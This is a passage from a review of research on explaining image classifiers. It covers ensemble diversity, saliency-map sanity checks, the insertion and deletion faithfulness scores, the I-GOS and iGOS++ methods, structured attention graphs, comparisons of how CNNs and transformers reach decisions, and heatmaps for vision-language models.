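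When trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, the generated ensemble was less confident than a standard one, which is the desired result. The published comparison covers confidence on the unfamiliar images only, so a system with low confidence on every image would also score well. It is therefore weaker evidence than an area under the curve, which takes both familiar and unfamiliar images into account. The generated classifiers did remain accurate on the digits, and a hundred of them together classified 99.3% correctly.

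In *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024) looked for a better way to make the members of an ensemble differ. For each network, they record in a table how similar its internal responses are for every pair of images in a batch. The angle φ between two tables measures how differently the networks represent the images. Comparing the networks' weights doesn't work well, because two networks can contain the same filters in a different order and compute the same thing.

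To push the networks apart, Smerkous and colleagues used a penalty of 1/φˢ, where s is a positive number. It grows steeply as the angle shrinks, much like the repulsion between two electric charges as they get closer. Simply reducing cos φ, which is 1 when the tables match, would barely separate two nearly identical networks, because its slope, −sin φ, is close to zero when φ is small. Smerkous and colleagues also trained the networks to give uncertain predictions on artificial images such as grids, lines and random noise, and to respond to these images differently from one another.

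With five networks trained on CIFAR-10, the full method distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with an area under the curve of 99.86%, compared with 96.18% for a plain ensemble. Most of the improvement depended on the artificial images; without them, the new penalty reached only 96.71%. House numbers are an easy test because they look very different from the training photographs. When the researchers trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, the method still scored 99.31% on house numbers but only 81.56% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 score was well above the plain ensemble's 66.85%, but it means the method rated a CIFAR-10 photograph as less suspicious than a TinyImageNet one almost a fifth of the time.

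These results date from 2024, so they don't show how the method compares with current methods. Li still lists methods for estimating "when a model should be trusted" among his research interests.

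## Experiments on how vision networks make decisions

Many early heatmaps barely depended on the network they were meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces a prediction back to the pixels while discarding negative signals, stayed the same however many layers had random weights. Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses a CNN's last convolutional layer to mark the regions that matter most for a category.

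In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without training. A map can therefore look convincing because objects have strong edges, regardless of what the network used to make its decision.

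*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these tests depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed on specially built images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing on ordinary photographs may therefore not mean that a method is faulty, but a map's appearance is still poor evidence that it is right.

Li's group ran into the same problem during its work for DARPA. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the group's first explanation system, which used a heatmap method. The method located objects well but was not always reliable about what had affected the classification. Li and his co-authors concluded that a heatmap needs a causal link to the network's decision.

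### Revealing and deleting pixels

Researchers can check for such a link by changing the image and seeing how the network responds. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced two scores for this in *RISE* (2018). The deletion score measures the network's confidence as pixels are removed from the photograph, starting with those the map ranks as most important. The insertion score measures confidence as pixels are restored to a blurred copy in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels changed. A good map has a low deletion score, because confidence falls quickly as pixels are removed, and a high insertion score, because it rises quickly as they are restored.

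Suppose restoring 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels raises confidence from zero to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The insertion score is 0.69. A map that ranked the pixels badly might produce confidences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, for a score of 0.34. Nobody has to mark where the object is to calculate the score, which is an advantage because a network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it.

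Either score can mislead on its own. A mask that disrupts a few fragile pixels, much as an adversarial example does, can get an excellent deletion score without covering what the network normally uses. The insertion score reveals this problem, because restoring only those pixels doesn't restore the prediction. But blurry, spread-out maps can still get good insertion scores. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), Qi, Khorram and Li therefore recommended considering the two scores together.

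### I-GOS and iGOS++

Qi and colleagues' own method, I-GOS, searches for the map that does best on something close to the deletion test. It gives each pixel a mask value M between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (unchanged) and minimises

f(M × image + (1 − M) × blurred image) + λ₁ × size(1 − M) + λ₂ × roughness(M)

Here f is the network's score for the category. The other two terms penalise large blurred areas and ragged masks, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. The result should be a small, smooth region that lowers the score the most when blurred.

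Fong and Vedaldi had already proposed this kind of search, but it was slow and could get stuck. An ordinary gradient shows only the effect of a tiny change to the mask, so the search may stop at a mask that no tiny change improves, even if a much better one lies further away. Blurring the entire image is known to bring f close to its minimum, so I-GOS averages the gradients at about 20 points between the current mask and the fully blurred image. This average is a better guide to the overall direction, and the penalties keep the search from blurring everything. I-GOS also adds random noise to the image at each point to make adversarial masks less likely.

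The table shows results on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, a standard 50-layer CNN. Grad-CAM can only produce a 7 × 7 map for this network.

| Method | Map size | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 224 × 224 | 0.047 | 0.496 | 17.0 |
| RISE | 224 × 224 | 0.120 | 0.564 | 61.8 |
| Integrated gradients alone | 224 × 224 | 0.091 | 0.292 | under 1 |
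| I-GOS | 224 × 224 | 0.042 | 0.585 | 6.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 × 7 | 0.168 | 0.652 | under 1 |
| I-GOS | 7 × 7 | 0.161 | 0.663 | 5.6 |

I-GOS had the best scores at both sizes, though its lead over Grad-CAM was small. Its deletion scores are good partly because it optimises nearly the same quantity. It doesn't optimise the insertion scores, so they are better evidence. On VGG-19, another CNN, removing the smoothness penalty slightly improved the deletion score, from 0.034 to 0.031, even though the insertion score fell from 0.525 to 0.371.

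The group's next method, *iGOS++* (2020) by Khorram, Lawson and Li, optimises insertion as well as deletion. It also discourages changes in the mask between neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which keeps the mask from splitting a single part of an object. According to the group's retrospective, insertion scores rose from 66% to 73% on 7 × 7 maps and from 59% to 72% on 28 × 28 maps. As before, part of the gain comes from optimising the same measure used for evaluation.

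These finer maps revealed the printed characters in the COVID-19 X-rays, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted only the chest in general. When the researchers blurred the chest and left the character visible, the network still classified the X-ray as COVID-19, which is much stronger evidence than the map alone that it relied on the character. Removing the characters from the data also made the classifiers work significantly better on new images.

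I-GOS often fails when the network's confidence is very low or its prediction is wrong. *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, the XAITK toolkit's documentation for both methods, repeats this warning. The limitation matters because wrong predictions are often the ones that most need explaining.

### Several explanations for one image

While developing I-GOS, the group found photographs, including one of a school bus, in which the network could recognise the object from a small region alone, but removing that region hardly lowered its confidence. The network evidently had another way to recognise the bus, which a single heatmap would not show.

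In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched systematically for these alternatives. They divided each ImageNet photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and looked for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches that give the network at least 90% of its confidence on the whole image but would fall short if any patch were removed. The 49 patches can be combined in more than 500 trillion ways, so they used beam search, which extends only the most promising combinations. Their widest search kept 15 combinations at a time, tried 15 one-patch additions to each, and kept the best 15 of the resulting 225.

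For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture, were enough. Grad-CAM and I-GOS found explanations that small for only about half of the images. Around 30% of the images had more than one explanation, counting two as different if they shared at most one patch. Shitole and colleagues also report an average of about five explanations per image under this rule, but this conflicts with their own finding that 59% of the images had only one. The finding that a sizeable minority of images have several explanations is safer to rely on than the average.

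They designed structured attention graphs to present these results to people. A graph starts with up to three dissimilar explanations. The versions below each explanation have one patch removed and are labelled with the network's new confidence. Further patches are removed until confidence falls below 40%. Readers can see which patches are essential to the network.

They tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, divided at random into three groups that saw structured attention graphs, I-GOS maps or Grad-CAM maps. For each of ten photographs, participants saw two partly covered versions and chose the one they thought the network would classify more confidently. Guessing would give five correct answers on average. The group that saw the graphs averaged 8.6, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Participants in the graph group also tended to be more confident when they were right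 than when they were wrong, but those in the other two groups did not.

Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graphs. Scores fell significantly without the feature that highlighted relevant parts of the graph when a participant clicked an answer, and also without the graph itself. An earlier design had not helped, although participants spent 140% more time on it than on questions with no explanation. Participants took 70% longer with the final version than with heatmaps.

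The study asked people to predict the network's behaviour, which is a better test of an explanation than asking them to name the object. In an earlier study by the group, explanations raised people's accuracy in distinguishing similar gulls from 56% to 72%, but this measured what they had learned about gulls rather than about the network. The group also found that simple heatmaps could increase people's trust in a network while leaving their predictions of its output no better, and sometimes worse.

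However, the conditions favoured the graphs. According to the retrospective, the task used images with multiple explanations, where a single heatmap is weakest, and the questions were about covering parts of an image, which is what the graphs illustrate. The results don't show whether graphs would help an engineer find a fault.

### Compositional and disjunctive networks

Jiang, Khorram and Li used the same search to compare whole networks in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022), the group's prize runner-up at CVPR 2024. They ran a beam search of width 5 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, again using a 7 × 7 grid, and blurred the hidden patches.

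They distinguished between compositional and disjunctive behaviour. A compositional network bases a confident prediction on many parts of the image, and losing one lowers its confidence only a little. A disjunctive network needs only one of several small sets of parts, but its confidence drops sharply if a set loses a member. Both can still recognise a partly hidden object. If a tree hides a bird's head, a compositional network still has most of its evidence, while a disjunctive one may use a set of patches around the wing and tail instead.

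To measure this, Jiang and colleagues removed patches one at a time from each minimal sufficient explanation and counted the subsets that kept at least 50% of the network's confidence on the full image. ResNet50 averaged 297 such subsets per image. ConvNeXt-T, a newer CNN with design ideas taken from transformers, averaged 5,360, and Swin-T, a transformer, averaged 7,268. The difference persisted when they trained several networks three times from different random starting points.

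How a network was trained also mattered. DeiT-S, another transformer, averaged 2,408 subsets, but a version trained to imitate a CNN averaged 468. That version also had more explanations per image (10.2 against 9.0), and they were smaller (5.8 patches against 7.7), so imitating a CNN had made it more disjunctive.

To find the cause, the researchers changed ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one feature at a time. Limiting how much of the image each layer combines at once reduced the number of subsets by about 40%. They were surprised that the choice of normalisation had a larger effect. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, using its values across a batch of images. Layer normalisation rescales an image's channels together, and group normalisation rescales them in groups. The table gives the average number of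 subsets for the modified networks.

| Modified network | Layer normalisation | Group normalisation | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with 3 × 3 filters | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin-T with smaller attention windows | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the number by 78% in both networks and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. In the ConvNeXt variant, the number and size of the explanations hardly changed, so having fewer patches to remove can't explain the fall. The normalisation experiment is the paper's best evidence about causes, since ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T differ in many ways. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the prediction. Their measurements of channel activity are consistent with this but don't prove it.

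The size of the gap between networks depends heavily on how the researchers hide patches. When they set hidden pixels to zero instead of blurring them, ConvNeXt-T's average fell from 5,360 to 769 and ResNet50's from 297 to 234, which shrank the gap from eighteenfold to about threefold. The order stayed the same, so the basic contrast holds, but the published check doesn't include the networks with different normalisation.

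A few images may also account for much of the average. ConvNeXt-T had about ten explanations per image, each with about six patches. Six patches form only 62 smaller combinations, so ten explanations of that size would give at most 620 subsets. The average was 5,360, so either some images have much larger explanations or the count includes the same subset more than once.

Jiang and colleagues stress that these are overall trends. Any of the networks can behave either way on a particular photograph, and on many photographs they all use similar features. The researchers leave open which behaviour is better and offer only intuitions about it. Depending on a few local features might make a network easier to fool with adversarial examples, and a compositional network may express partial confidence more easily. A disjunctive network could be more useful when a machine has to make a firm decision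 about a partly hidden object.

### Trying one network's map on another

Two networks could both be compositional and still use different parts of the image. Jiang and colleagues introduced cross-testing to investigate this. They made an iGOS++ map for one network, restored pixels in the map's order of importance, and measured a second network's confidence. A high insertion score means that the features important to the first network are also useful to the second.

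Networks of the same type generally scored well on each other's maps. Older CNNs, newer CNNs, ConvNeXts and transformers formed separate groups, and transformers that learned from a CNN were closer to the CNNs. Swapping the two networks in a test also changed the score. Maps made for VGG-19 scored 0.82 on ConvNeXt-T, but maps made for ConvNeXt-T scored only 0.65 on VGG-19. The researchers infer that older CNNs use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use.

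Part of such a difference can come from the mapping method. With another method, Score-CAM, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.75 on VGG-19's maps but only 0.63 on its own. If each map shows what its own network uses, ConvNeXt-T should score higher on its own maps, so Score-CAM probably works poorly on ConvNeXt-T. The iGOS++ results are more convincing because ConvNeXt-T scored 0.95 on its own maps with that method.

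If networks use different features, combining their predictions should improve accuracy. Averaging the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer version of ResNet50 gave 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.1% for the best of the three alone. But averaging similar networks often helps too, and the paper doesn't report results for that.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary sentences, so there is no single category score for a heatmap to explain. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, a study that Li co-wrote, adapted iGOS++ to this problem. Much of an answer hardly depends on the picture. Once a model has produced the start of "Leonardo", for example, it can complete "da Vinci" from its knowledge of language. They therefore compared the probability of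 each token, a word or piece of a word, with the real image and with a blurred one:

log P(token | image) − log P(token | blurred image)

They kept the tokens with the largest differences, excluding the first token of the answer, and searched for the part of the image that most affected those tokens.

On questions from MMVP, a benchmark designed to require careful use of images, their maps for the model LLaVA-1.5 had a deletion score of 0.37 and an insertion score of 0.81. Grad-CAM scored 0.68 and 0.44. A method more recent than Grad-CAM scored 0.40 and 0.81, but the new method's lead over it was larger on other benchmarks.

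Some answers depended little on the image. Blurring it lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% on a quarter of the MMVP questions. Xing and colleagues excluded questions like these from the rest of the study, which left between 34% and 47% of each of the three benchmarks they filtered. The maps therefore describe only what models do when they clearly use the image.

The team also judged 100 examples by eye. Models often got spatial and reasoning questions wrong even when the map marked the right region, and sometimes answered correctly when it marked an irrelevant one. When asked for the colour of a flower, one model answered "yellow", and the map showed that it had used the centre of the flower instead of the petals. Relevance was a human judgement, though, and Li's group had long warned against judging networks by human intuition.

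Changing the vision part of a model had a significant effect on the maps (p = 0.0008), while changing the size of its language model did not (p = 0.121). The test may have been too weak to detect an effect of size, and the models are now several generations old.

### How far to trust the scores

Researchers still disagree about the insertion and deletion scores used throughout this work. Li and his co-authors called insertion "significantly more important" in their retrospective because it exposes adversarial masks. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion instead. Deletion starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image far from it and favours spread-out maps, which restore more secondary information. The paper's experiments started from a black image, and the heavy blur that Li's group uses should reduce the problem with the starting image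 but not the bias towards spread-out maps. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion tends to favour broad maps, and does not rank methods by it alone. Qi and colleagues' original advice to use both scores has held up better than the later preference for insertion.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers may replace pixels in different ways. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the original insertion test starts from a blurred image, while the original deletion test sets pixels to zero. Qi and colleagues used a stronger blur for both, because the original blur sometimes left enough detail for the network to recognise the object. RISE's scores in their comparison therefore differ from those its developers published. Because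 the choice of replacement can affect scores, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly, evaluates its maps with more than one.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, adds that results also depend on the size of the altered regions and on whether the test measures confidence in the predicted category or in the correct one. The two categories are the same when the prediction is correct, but if a network mistakes a husky for a wolf, the pixels that raised its score for "wolf" may not be the ones that lowered its score for "husky", so a map that explains one score may not explain the other.
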